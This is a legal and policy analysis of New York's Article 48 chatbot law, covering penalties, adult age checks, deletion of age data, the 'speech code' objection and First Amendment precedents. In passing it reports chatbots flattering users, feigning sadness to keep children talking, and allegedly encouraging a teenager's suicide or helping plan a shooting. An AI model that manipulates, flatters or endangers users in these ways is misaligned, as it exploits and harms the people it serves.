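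An operator may also keep information that another state or federal law or regulation requires it to keep. A company that runs both a social media platform and a chatbot might use this exception for its platform's users, because the SAFE rules, as Inside Privacy described them, require companies to keep records for five years. A company that offers only a chatbot has a weaker claim, because Article 48 adopts the SAFE rules' methods but not clearly their record-keeping duties.

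### Penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce Article 48. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, five times the maximum under the SAFE for Kids Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that Article 47 sets its penalty per day. Article 48 does not specify whether a violation means one user, one conversation or one output. If a company gave the restricted features to 10,000 people without checking their ages and a court counted each person as one violation, the maximum would be $250 million.

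The operator breaks the law when it provides the features without a check, even if all 10,000 users are adults. The attorney general does not have to show that a minor used the features or that anyone was harmed. She might well focus on cases that involve children, but a cautious company cannot count on that, so it has a reason to check adults whose age is obvious from years of conversation.

The attorney general can also ask a court for damages, repayment of money, surrender of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For an AI company, losing a trained model could cost far more than the fines. She can also sue a company that is "about to" commit a violation. Her office must run a website where the public can file complaints. Companies cannot use their terms of service to escape liability. A court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable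 if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and that structure would keep the state from recovering what they owe.

The law gives operators little credit for trying to comply. California's new chatbot law, SB 1119, generally asks for "reasonable measures" and adds risk assessments and independent audits, and Brinsa observed that this gives a company a process to point to. New York offers no comparable process for the chatbot's behavior. The age check is the closest thing to one, because an operator that has properly checked that a user is an adult no longer has to worry about what the chatbot tells that person, at least under Article 48. The penalties don't discourage operators from turning adults away by mistake, since an operator that does this to thousands of adults owes them nothing under this law.

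### Rules and responses since the signing

The act authorized the attorney general to start writing regulations under Article 48 immediately, rather than in January. Bot Mutiny looked for regulations, enforcement actions and court decisions under the law and had found none by 30 October. New rules could settle matters that affect adults, including whether an inconclusive age check counts in their favor and whether they keep a choice of methods.

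Tech:NYC, a technology industry group whose members include Google and Meta, called the law deeply flawed and said it could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants, according to Brinsa. Brinsa names no operator that has decided whether to check adults' ages or remove the features, and advised companies not to base their plans on a lawsuit that might never come. The law is due to start on 1 January, which gave companies about nine weeks from the signing to decide.

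## The argument that adults must verify their age, November 2026

On 9 November 2026, twelve days after Hochul signed the law, Cindy Harper attacked it in an article for Reclaim The Net. The site campaigns for online free speech and privacy and reports the news from that standpoint, so the article is a better guide to the objection than to the law. Harper argued that New York would treat everyone as a child until shown otherwise, so adults would have to prove their age. Operators would need more than one method of checking age, and Harper argued that the proof would be stored with the record of what people had told the chatbot. Harper also called the list of restricted features a speech code for software, which is a separate argument about what the state may regulate.

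The Business Council had already complained in May that adults would face an age check. Harper's point about the chat record goes further, because people tell chatbots things they would not post on social media.

### Whether everyone counts as a child

Harper is right about the restricted features. They stay off for everyone who has not passed an age check, so a 60-year-old who has not taken one gets the same limited version as a 14-year-old.

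The claim is wrong about the chatbot as a whole. Without any age check, a 60-year-old and a minor can both ask it to explain a lease, translate a letter or find the mistake in a spreadsheet. The law also does not class the 60-year-old as a minor. The practical difference is that the 60-year-old can end the restrictions by passing a check.

Operators could restrict adults more than the law requires, which would make Harper's claim truer. OpenAI already has a teen version of ChatGPT, and the simplest way to comply might be to move every New Yorker whose age it hasn't checked into that version. But the teen version also restricts graphic violence, which is not one of the twelve restricted features. A 60-year-old writing a war novel would then lose content that Article 48 lets the operator provide to anyone.

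An operator could also keep the burden small by asking for a check only when someone wants a restricted feature, as EPIC proposed for social media. A user in Albany could chat without a check until they asked the chatbot to play a hiring manager in a practice interview, and only then see a request for a selfie. This works less well for opinions and compliments, which come up in ordinary replies without the user asking for them. An operator that wanted to keep them would have a reason to ask for a check at the start.

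### What counts as proof

Harper's word "prove" is common. In July, Vielkind reported that New Yorkers would "need to prove they're adults" to keep scrolling through their feeds. Popular AI asked whether the chatbot law would make adults prove their age and answered, "Potentially, yes." The statute uses "age assurance" and "determination" instead. Many people who read that they must "prove" their age will think they have to show a document such as a passport.

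The claim that adults must verify their age is correct, because clicking a button that says "I am over 18" is not enough. But the law accepts much weaker evidence than a passport, such as a face scan or an email lookup.

A 45-year-old who has used the same email address for twenty years might pass such a lookup in seconds. If the operator infers her age from how she uses her account, she might not notice a check at all. It would be odd to say she had proved her age, because the company reached its conclusion without her help. "Prove" is a fair word for what a 19-year-old with a new account and a young face might have to do. The company would have little information about him, he might fail the face scan, and he could end up needing his driver's license.

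Adults have nothing to prove if the operator removes the restricted features for everyone in New York, but then no adult can have them.

### More than one method

Harper claims that the law requires more than one method, and LaCasse also reported that providers must verify users by "employing multiple age assurance methods". Some readers could take this to mean that every adult must pass several checks.

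The duty is to "make available" more than one method of checking age, and a user needs to pass only one. An adult whom a face scan rejects can therefore try another method. But the duty comes from the fallback standard and may end when the SAFE rules take effect. Critics who want age checks to be easier on adults should want the duty to continue.

A second attempt does reduce privacy, because an adult who fails a face scan and then uploads a driver's license has handed over two kinds of sensitive data instead of one. The law requires the operator to delete the data immediately after "an attempt" to determine someone's age, whether or not the attempt succeeds, so the operator must delete the selfie without waiting to see whether the license works.

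### Age data beside the chat record

Harper's most serious claim is that operators will keep proof of age with the chat record. Whether they will do so depends on what "proof" means. After a check, an operator may have the evidence (a selfie, an image of a license, or a date of birth), the result, and the conversations.

Section 1804 in the New York State Senate's text requires operators to immediately delete information collected for an age check and forbids using it for anything except determining age. The law therefore bars an operator from matching the name on a license to a user's conversations, training a model on the selfie or selling the date of birth. If Harper means that operators will store copies of people's IDs with their chats, the law forbids that.

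The operator can probably keep the result of an age check. The fallback standard requires a method that will "reasonably minimize the retention" of information collected for age checks, and there would be little to minimize if the operator had to delete all of it immediately. This is weak evidence, since the drafters may have repeated themselves. If so, the operator could keep a note beside the chats that the user passed a face scan on 3 January. The note would reveal little, because it does not name the user and most adults would not mind a company knowing that they are adults.

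The outside companies that run many age checks are a bigger concern, because they often receive the documents. The deletion duty may cover them too. It applies to "information collected" for an age check, whoever holds it, and the attorney general can sue "any person" who breaks the article. An age-check company could argue that the article was meant to regulate chatbot operators, not their suppliers. The attorney general could settle the question by regulation.

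The duty has an exception for information that other laws require an operator to keep. The exception will widen whenever lawmakers or regulators add a requirement to keep age-check records, even if nobody amends Article 48.

The exception could also apply in lawsuits. Suppose a face scan mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, and his parents sue after a chatbot encourages him to hurt himself. The selfie would be important evidence, which a company generally has to preserve once it expects a lawsuit. In most cases, though, the operator would have deleted the selfie long before anyone thought of suing.

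The law does not guarantee adults an anonymous way to verify their age, because an operator can instead offer a method that does not use government ID, such as a face scan. Even if an operator offers an anonymous method, an outside company may learn who the user is.

Article 48 does not require anyone to delete the conversations themselves. A hacker who broke into an operator's systems could take them whether or not the operator had checked anyone's age. How much an age check adds to that risk depends on how much the operator already knows about the user.

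| User | What the operator probably knows already | What an age check could add |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber who pays by credit card | Name, billing details, email address and chats | A face or an ID, until deleted; almost nothing if the operator looks up the existing email address |
| Person with a free account, a false name and a new email address | Chats and technical data, such as an internet address | A face, an ID or an older email address that reveals who the person is |
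| Visitor without an account | The current chat and technical data | The same, plus a marker for recognizing the visitor next time |

The person with the false name has much more anonymity to lose than the subscriber, who has little. If the operator checks age by looking up an email address, a new address has no history to check, so this person would have to supply an older one, perhaps the one they use for their bank. The operator would have to delete an address given only for the age check, but if it also made the address the account login, it could argue that it had another reason to keep it.

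NetChoice made a broader version of Harper's claim about the SAFE rules. It warned that users' identifying information would have to be stored somewhere and would attract hackers. The deletion duty is meant to stop companies from accumulating this information. Users still have to trust companies to delete it, and Discord's leak of ID photos is a reason to doubt that they will.

Age inference doesn't require documents, but it raises a different privacy problem because a system like OpenAI's uses people's conversations as evidence of their age. An adult who objects to uploading a selfie may be just as unhappy to learn that software has been judging their age this way.

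### Why a conversation differs from a feed

New York first wrote this kind of age-check rule for social media feeds. A social media company records what people watch and for how long, and guesses at the reasons. Someone who watches ten videos about divorce might be a lawyer, a student or an unhappy spouse. A woman who asks a chatbot how to tell her husband that she is leaving reveals her reason for asking. If her name were attached to that conversation, her husband, his lawyer or her employer could learn that she plans to leave him.

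The law's supporters have made much the same point about intimacy. Common Sense Media wrote in its fact sheet that chatbots simulate intimacy through "emotional mirroring, persistent validation, and constant availability". The group was writing about minors, but adults use the same products, and many probably confide in chatbots too. The more persuasive the argument about intimacy is, the more care an age check for chatbots needs.

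Chatbots differ from social media in degree, since social media accounts can also hold private messages and locations, and many carry the user's real name. Still, an age-check rule that is acceptable for a social media feed may need stronger privacy safeguards for a chatbot, such as a right to an anonymous method. Article 48 does have a stricter deletion duty than the SAFE rules.

### What an adult loses by declining

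Adults who decline a check lose part of the chatbot's memory, because the 12-hour limit on using health details and other personal matters stays in place. The chatbot could still remember how a company's database is organized, but it could not use the fact that the user's father has dementia. The statute does not define "personal", so a cautious operator might switch off all memory for people who have not passed a check.

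Common Sense Media's fact sheet listed "user data retention" among the features that simulate companionship. A chatbot that asks a lonely teenager about yesterday's argument with a friend does seem more like a friend. But the same memory saves a 50-year-old who is caring for a parent from explaining the medicines, the doctors and the family quarrels again every evening. She could restore much of what she lost by pasting a page of notes into each new conversation, since the chatbot would then have received the information within the past 12 hours, but doing so would be a nuisance.

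Other losses have no such workaround. The chatbot could not play a human character, so a man learning Spanish could not practice ordering dinner from a pretend waiter. It could not write sexually explicit fiction or help anyone abuse drugs, and a cautious operator might also refuse to explain how to test a pill for fentanyl, although the answer could save an adult's life.

Some adults may prefer the restricted version. They would get less flattery, and the chatbot would not bring up an old illness or a past breakup. The limit on memory would protect their privacy only in part, because the operator may still store the information.

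The choice of whether to take the age check is hardest for people who confide in a chatbot, because they gain the most from its memory and have the most to fear if someone connects their conversations to their name. A person who asks only for recipes has little to lose whether they take the check or refuse it.

### How officials and supporters answered

Officials had defended age checks before Harper's article appeared. When the state announced the final SAFE rules in July, Hochul said, "Age confirmation is everything," according to the transcript excerpt in Gigafact's *Age confirmation is everything*. She said that when social media companies told her they could not know whether someone was under 18, she replied that people use AI to figure it out.

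This is a reasonable answer to companies that call age checks impossible, and OpenAI's system suggests that she had a point. It is weaker on privacy. A company that estimates people's ages without asking has to analyze information about them, and it will sometimes be wrong.

At the October signing, Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). The risk to children is the best argument for accepting some inconvenience to adults. But it doesn't show how much inconvenience is necessary, or whether all twelve features are dangerous enough to justify a check.

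Attorney General James said in July that the SAFE rules made sure technology companies were "doing their part to keep kids safe", according to Hughes (2026), in *New NYS law aims to block kids from personalized social media feeds*. She reportedly also said that month that it was "not a question of privacy". Harper's article came more than three months later, so she cannot have been answering it. Privacy is at least part of the question, since her own rules limit companies to the minimum data needed and forbid them to use it for anything else. Her remark is easier to defend if she meant that those limits deal with the problem.

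Common Sense Media called the chatbot bill's age-check methods "privacy protective" and, when the SAFE rules came out, praised the requirement to minimize the collection and retention of personal information. These are real protections, and NetChoice's statement did not mention them. But Common Sense Media did not discuss the anonymity of adults who use a chatbot under a false name, or how anyone would confirm that a company had deleted their data.

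Sacha Haworth, executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, credited lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates, "not … the industry it regulates", with writing the bill (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). The bill's authorship is a fair reason to be wary of objections from technology companies, but it does not address the objections of privacy campaigners who also distrust those companies.

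Some supporters regard technology companies as the main threat to privacy. Annmarie Lanesey, who runs Can Code Communities, complained that commercial platforms have "unprecedented access" to children's attention, thoughts and vulnerabilities, according to Hughes. Lanesey was speaking about social media, but the concern applies at least as well to chatbots. Article 48 responds by limiting what a chatbot may do with the private things a child tells it. An operator that gives children this protection while leaving features on for adults has to learn something about everyone who wants those features.

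### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to age checks on broader grounds than Harper does. *EFF to New York* (Tsukayama, 2024) summarizes the comments EFF sent to New York's attorney general in 2024. EFF argued that young people themselves have a right to speak and find information online, and that protecting them should not require "sweeping online surveillance and censorship".

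A perfectly accurate and anonymous age check would answer most of Harper's complaint about adults, but it would not satisfy EFF, because it would still keep 16-year-olds from whatever the law reserves for adults. EFF made this argument before New York had a chatbot bill, and it fits some parts of Article 48 better than others. A 16-year-old can still ask a chatbot about history, medicine or politics without a check, but loses more if they want to write a story with a chatbot that plays a human character.

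EFF has also pointed out how many age rules are arriving at once. Alajaji (2026) wrote in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* on 24 November that social media browsing in the two states would look "noticeably different" in January 2027. Three California laws are due to start on 1 January, and New York's SAFE rules on 25 January. Chatbot age checks will add to these.

An adult in Buffalo who uses two chatbots and three social media platforms could face five age checks within a month. Each might take only a minute, but the checks could involve five different companies, and the user would have to trust each one to delete a selfie or an ID. Article 48 does not require an operator to accept a check that another company has already done.

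## The argument that the law is a speech code for software

Harper's article also called Article 48's list of restricted features a speech code for software. Speech codes are rules about what people may say. Several American universities wrote them in the late 1980s to punish offensive remarks, and courts struck some down. The accusation doesn't depend on how age checks work, because it concerns what a chatbot may say to a 16-year-old. The First Amendment protects 16-year-olds too, though less fully than adults.

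### Rules about outputs

Most of the twelve items that Article 48 calls "design features" describe what a chatbot says. In the New York State Senate's text, nine restrict features that "generate" certain kinds of output, such as flattery or personal opinions. A tenth, on deceiving minors about the chatbot's nature, also concerns outputs because of how the law defines deception. The other two are the 12-hour limit on using personal information and the attorney general's power to add features.

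Deciding whether an operator has broken one of those ten rules requires reading the chatbot's replies and judging their meaning. Courts call such a rule content-based and usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must then prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass that test.

Some of the rules also favor one side of a question. A chatbot may warn a student against starving herself but may not endorse it, and it may criticize her poem but not flatter her about it. Courts call this viewpoint discrimination and tolerate it even less. The rule on personal opinions is neutral only because it covers every opinion a chatbot presents as its own, including that bullying is wrong.

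The attorney general can add features to the list by regulation, but only those that simulate companionship or a relationship with the user, or that deceive minors. She could not use this power to ban criticism of the governor, though the rule on opinions already applies to such criticism if the chatbot presents it as its own view.

### A safety rule for a product

Supporters can answer that the law regulates how companies build a product that children use. Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, playing on the users' attachment and guilt to keep them talking. A company that builds such a chatbot is trying to keep the child online, not to express a message about sadness.

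The law's definition of deception fits this account. It covers outputs with the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". New York courts have long used similar words in consumer fraud cases, and fraud is one of the few kinds of speech that a state may punish without passing strict scrutiny. But only the seventh restriction and part of the eighth use that definition. The rest apply even to a chatbot that deceives nobody, such as one that begins every reply by stating that it is a machine.

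The law's sponsor, Gonzalez, said it put "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children", according to LaCasse. A lawyer challenging the law could quote that remark in court as evidence that it regulates speech.

Supporters can also point out that Article 48 lets adults who pass a check receive everything on the list. "Speech code" is therefore a poor description of the law's effect on them, since a campus code applied to everyone on campus. This argument doesn't help a 16-year-old who wants a chatbot's opinion, and it doesn't address the burden of the check itself, which is at issue in the lawsuit over the SAFE rules.

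### Three replies to a student

Suppose a 16-year-old in Yonkers uses a chatbot without passing an age check. She asks for comments on an essay, mentions that she made the soccer team, and asks whether to read *Frankenstein* or *Dracula* for a report on ambition.

| Reply | Restriction that may apply | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a wonderful essay." | Flattery, and perhaps personal opinions | "The second paragraph supports your thesis with two examples." |
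| "I'm happy for you!" | Suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions | "Congratulations on making the team." |
| "I'd read *Frankenstein*." | Personal opinions | "*Frankenstein* is shorter, and ambition is its main theme." |

Praise is the hardest to judge. Article 48 doesn't define flattery, which ordinarily means excessive or insincere praise. A chatbot's reply calling an essay wonderful may be lawful if the essay is that good but a violation if it is mediocre. The attorney general's lawyers would have to judge the essay's quality, which supports the argument that the law is a speech code.

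A true design rule would require a pattern. For example, if a tester submitted 100 good essays and 100 poor ones, and a chatbot called 95 of each "wonderful", the chatbot would clearly be praising students to please them. Article 48 doesn't require a pattern, because it covers features that produce a restricted output "at any point".

"I'm happy for you" breaks the rule on human emotions if the operator and the court read it literally. It is also the reply the state could most easily defend restricting, because it amounts to a false claim about a product. Still, people use the phrase as a courtesy, like the "we're sorry" for the wait in a recorded phone message. Hearing it once is unlikely to hurt a student, and the harm supporters describe comes from a long series of such remarks.

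The rule on opinions covers outputs "framed as" the chatbot's own, even when the user asks for an opinion. The safer version points the student to the same book and gives her reasons, so the rule takes little information away from her, but this also makes its benefit hard to see. The state could argue that "I'd read" makes the chatbot seem like a person with tastes, but the legislature weakened that argument in May when it dropped its ban on first-person pronouns.

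### The vagueness objections

The uncertainty about the essay is itself a legal problem. Under the vagueness doctrine, a law must be clear enough for people of ordinary intelligence to know what it prohibits. Otherwise they can't comply, and officials can enforce it however they like. Courts apply the doctrine more strictly to laws that affect speech, because people who are unsure of a rule tend to say less than it allows.

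Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories in the law were broadly worded or undefined. Gluck said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". This is a criticism of the law's drafting, not its constitutionality. Gluck also ranked New York's and California's new laws as the most comprehensive so far and expected that other states might copy them.

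The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected more strongly. In a letter dated 4 June, the day the Senate voted, CCIA (2026) argued that companies could not tell in advance whether their products complied. For example, it said the rule against encouraging users to "self-isolate" could stop a chatbot from giving basic public health warnings. Taken literally, the rule would cover advice to stay home with the flu, but a court would probably read it more narrowly because the same clause also covers secrecy and avoiding professional help.

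Two of the letter's other examples are weaker because they don't match the final text. CCIA objected to a rule against putting flattery ahead of the user's safety, but the legislature had removed the words about safety on 11 May. It also complained about the phrase "simulate companionship", which in the final text only limits what the attorney general may add.

The law's vagueness about flattery could lead operators to block harmless compliments. Suppose a chatbot gives students 1,000 compliments, and an operator's lawyers are sure that 700 are lawful and 50 are flattery but can't classify the other 250. With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a cautious operator would block all 300 that might be unlawful, although most of them could be harmless. The attorney general has the power to write a regulation defining flattery, which would shrink the uncertain group.

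Besides objecting to vagueness, CCIA argued that the bill restricted too much. It predicted that students would lose adaptive tutoring and special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners, and warned that minors might move to foreign or underground companion services. It wanted the age limit lowered from 18 to 13, arguing that a 16-year-old doing research for school needs a wider range of material than a 7-year-old. Article 48 treats the two alike, which makes it harder to call narrowly tailored. But a limit of 13 would leave out teenagers like the 16-year-old whose mother's letter Hochul shared at the signing.

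### Whether chatbot output is speech at all

These objections depend largely on whether the First Amendment covers what a chatbot writes. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argues that it does. In *Same old playbook, new target*, FIRE accepts that software has no rights of its own, but argues that the protection comes from the developers who design the chatbot and the users who write the prompts. It says this protection doesn't disappear because the words depend on computer code.

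FIRE was writing about other bills, including New York's S 5668, which would fine companies when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply led to harm. Its argument about code also applies to Article 48, but its complaint about policing misinformation does not, because Article 48 has no general rule against false statements.

The developers' side of the argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Florida and Texas had limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to chatbots and regards AI companies' choices of training data, training aims and guardrails as expressive too.

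Justice Amy Coney Barrett was less sure. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, she asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which ones qualify. The same doubt applies to a chatbot's replies, because nobody at the company chose the sentence that the student in Yonkers reads. A company can hardly claim to express itself through flattery if it treats that flattery as a fault, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 for flattering users too much. OpenAI's decision to remove the flattery looks much more like an editor's choice.

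A federal court in Orlando faced the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI after her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Garcia replied that speech requires a human who intends to communicate. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that she cited an earlier case about Blackie, a talking cat, in which the judges held that an animal has no right to free speech.

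In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words that a language model strings together are expressive. She found Barrett's doubts instructive. She also let the product liability claims proceed, but only as far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

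This ruling offers little to supporters of Article 48. Lyons (2026) pointed out in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that Conway left the question open and the parties settled before any court answered it. Conway's distinction between a defective app and the ideas in it helps the state when a chatbot feigns sadness to prolong a conversation, but not when it recommends *Frankenstein*. FIRE argued in a brief that the decision broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

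Opponents of Article 48 can also avoid Barrett's question by relying on the rights of listeners. *The Listener's First Amendment* argues that the court in *Garcia* focused too much on the speaker, since courts have protected listeners in their own right for half a century. On this view, the student has a right to read the reply whether or not anyone intended to say it. This seems to be the opponents' most promising argument, because it doesn't require them to find a human author.

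Leaving chatbot output unprotected would also give governments a lot of power. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quoted one expert, Branum, who warned that a government could then require chatbots to recognize only two genders. A court that dislikes this result will probably protect at least some output.

Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a pending federal case over the shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man killed there alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A ruling for her might have little bearing on compliments and opinions, because helping to plan a murder is much closer to a crime.

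### What a state may keep from minors

If chatbot output is speech, the nearest precedent on minors is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale and rental of violent video games to anyone under 18. The Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do, and that a state can't create a category of speech that is unprotected only for children. It found California's studies insufficient because they showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression.

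*Brown* weakens New York's position in several ways. Adults could buy any game under California's law, but that did not save it, because the Court was considering minors' rights. Parents could also buy the games for their children, whereas Article 48 gives parents no way to turn the restricted features on. New York's evidence also does not show how often a compliment or an opinion harms anyone.

The state's best reply is that a chatbot talks to a child about the child's own life. A video game character who urges the player to jump is speaking to someone in a story, but a chatbot that urges a suicidal 15-year-old to jump is speaking to the 15-year-old, so the risk is far more direct than the one California described. That reply works well for self-harm but doesn't explain why the law forbids a chatbot to play Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson.

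A newer decision makes the state's "design feature" argument harder to defend. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided 8–1 on 31 March 2026, a Colorado counselor challenged a ban on trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado said it was regulating treatment. The Court replied that the counselor only talked to her clients, and that calling speech a "treatment" doesn't make it conduct. The law discriminated by viewpoint because it let her support a client's gender transition but not discourage it. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts had not examined the law strictly enough.

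New York could be in a similar position if "design feature" is only a label for what a chatbot says. Like Colorado, it is trying to protect minors' mental health by regulating conversation. One large difference is that the counselor in *Chiles* is a person with views of her own. If a court adopts Barrett's doubts about AI, *Chiles* may not apply to chatbots at all.

*Chiles* also weakens any comparison between Article 48 and lawsuits like Garcia's. Colorado pointed out that patients have always been able to sue for malpractice. The Court answered that such a patient must prove an injury and its cause, which leaves room for protected speech, while Colorado could punish a counselor merely for expressing a view. Article 48 likewise requires no proof of injury. In May the legislature removed the part of the bill that most resembled a malpractice claim, which was injured users' right to sue.

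### Recent rulings on "features"

Lower courts have disagreed about laws that restrict how social media products work. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against designs, algorithms and features that platforms know to be harmful. Although the law was worded as a restriction on product features, the judge found that it prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

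California did better in August 2026, when a judge refused to block its restrictions on personalized feeds for minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reported that the judge treated such a feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not as the platform's speech. New York could make a similar argument about a sycophantic chatbot, which repeats the user's views back to please them. The comparison isn't perfect, because a feed rearranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes new sentences. It also fits a chatbot's personal opinions badly, since an opinion that disagrees with the user doesn't mirror the user's views.

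The only ruling cited here on AI output concerns images. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal judge to block the ban. The judge refused, finding that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favor, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized another part of the reasoning, that xAI's alleged loss of First Amendment rights was not "irreparable" because the company had waited almost three months to sue. A chatbot company that wants to block Article 48 early therefore has a reason to sue promptly.

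Challengers also have to decide how much of the law to attack. *Moody* made it harder to strike down a whole law at once, because a court must consider all of the law's applications and ask whether the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. Masnick reported in June 2026 that a Florida judge had found that state's social media law "literally impossible" to obey but still sent the case to trial because of *Moody*, five years after first blocking the law. A challenge to all of Article 48 would have to address its rules on suicide and sexual material, where the state's case is strongest. Opponents would probably do better to attack the rules on opinions and flattery separately.

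### Which features are easiest to defend

The ban on sexually explicit material looks safest. Since *Ginsberg v. New York* in 1968, the Supreme Court has let states keep sexual material from minors even when adults may have it, and *Brown* did not change that rule. But Article 48 takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal law about images, which is little help in judging text, and the ban has no exception for serious literature.

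The rule against deceiving minors about whether the chatbot is a machine resembles ordinary consumer protection. A company has little legitimate interest in persuading a 12-year-old that its software is alive.

The state also has a very strong interest in stopping chatbots from encouraging suicide and self-harm. Some of that speech may be so closely tied to a crime that the First Amendment doesn't protect it. But the rule also bars endorsing disordered eating and alcohol abuse, which is viewpoint discrimination in the sense of *Chiles*. AEI's *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity as speech that a state may punish for its content, and a chatbot's praise for a crash diet doesn't fit any of these categories. New York would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which it might do for speech that encourages self-harm.

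The rule on secrecy and isolation bans encouraging secrecy, but only about conversations with the chatbot. A teenager could still get advice on whether to tell hostile parents that he is gay. The ban on discouraging professional help is broader and would literally cover "You don't need a doctor for a paper cut."

The 12-hour limit on personal information falls between a speech rule and a design rule. It regulates data more than words, which favors the state, but the Supreme Court has sometimes treated limits on using information as limits on speech. The rule on engagement is the closest to a design rule, but it is poorly drafted. It applies when outputs that maximize engagement override the chatbot's own safety guardrails, so it would not apply to a chatbot that has none.

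The rules on relationships, emotions and unprompted remarks about the user's feelings each cover a serious risk and a lot of harmless talk. New York can probably stop a chatbot from claiming to be a child's therapist, but it will have more trouble stopping one from saying "as your tutor" or "that sounds stressful". The rule on human characters conflicts most clearly with *Brown*, because it restricts fiction even when the user asked for a story and knows it is one.

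The rules on flattery and personal opinions look hardest to defend. A chatbot can do real damage by agreeing with a teenager's delusion or plan to stop eating, and a rule limited to such cases might survive a legal challenge. The original bill's narrower rule came close to that, but the signed law also covers a compliment on a haircut. The rule on opinions isn't tied to danger, since it covers opinions about politics, novels and pizza toppings.

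## The lawsuit over New York's age checks and the precedents that bear on it

Even if New York can restrict what chatbots tell minors, it may not be able to make adults pass an age check. A federal court will probably consider that question first for social media. On 23 November 2026 NetChoice sued Attorney General James in the Southern District of New York. *NetChoice v. James* challenges the SAFE for Kids Act and its rules, not Article 48, but Article 48 borrows its age-check methods from them.

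NetChoice argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and that adults must give up privacy to keep their personalized feeds, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). It also argues that minors could miss information they would otherwise see. The complaint cites the state's estimate of how many people the checks would deter. NetChoice wants an order barring enforcement of the rules, which take effect nine weeks after it sued.

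The state says publicly that the law addresses how certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms. The attorney general's guidance adds that search results and posts from accounts a minor follows can fall outside the restrictions. By 28 November there were no reports of a ruling or a formal reply from the state. James could argue that NetChoice's request is less urgent than the group claims, because it sued almost four months after the final rules came out. The Minnesota judge who ruled against xAI counted a shorter delay against the company.

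NetChoice has also sued over a New York law requiring warning labels about addictive features on social media (Mion, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, 2026), and it has sued Vermont (Dickerson, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, 2026). None of these cases concerns chatbots, and nobody appears to have sued over Article 48 yet. If NetChoice wins *NetChoice v. James*, chatbot operators would still have to check ages under the fallback standard, but opponents of Article 48 could cite the court's reasons.

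### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

How much a state must prove to defend a speech law depends on the kind of law it has passed. Suppose a city bans loudspeakers near a hospital at night. The ban applies equally to hymns and protest songs, so a court would apply intermediate scrutiny. The city must show that the ban serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, in this case patients' sleep, and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The ban could survive even if a volume limit would have restricted slightly less speech.

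If the city banned only protest songs, the court would apply strict scrutiny, which would require the city to use the least restrictive means of protecting the patients. The ban would fail if a volume limit protected them just as well. States sometimes pass this test. The lead opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), an Ohio case, lists several laws that survived it, including a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money.

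A court will apply intermediate scrutiny to an age check for adults if it sees the check as a side effect of a proper rule for minors, and strict scrutiny if it sees the check as a direct, content-based restriction on what adults may read or hear.

### From *Reno* to *Paxton*

In 1996 Congress made it a crime to send minors "indecent" material online or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. A website could defend itself by showing that it had required a credit card or an adult access code. The Supreme Court struck down these rules in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), except where they covered obscenity. The rules were vague and covered a lot of speech that adults had a right to exchange, such as discussions of safe sex. The defense for sites that checked ages didn't save the rules, because people who ran free websites could not afford the checks.

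Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law for commercial websites that posted sexual material harmful to minors. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) the Court voted 5–4 to keep that law blocked while the case continued. It applied strict scrutiny and found the government had not shown that filtering software would work less well than the law. A filter restricts one family's computer, while a credit card check restricts every adult who visits the site. Filters can also block foreign websites, which an American law may not reach.

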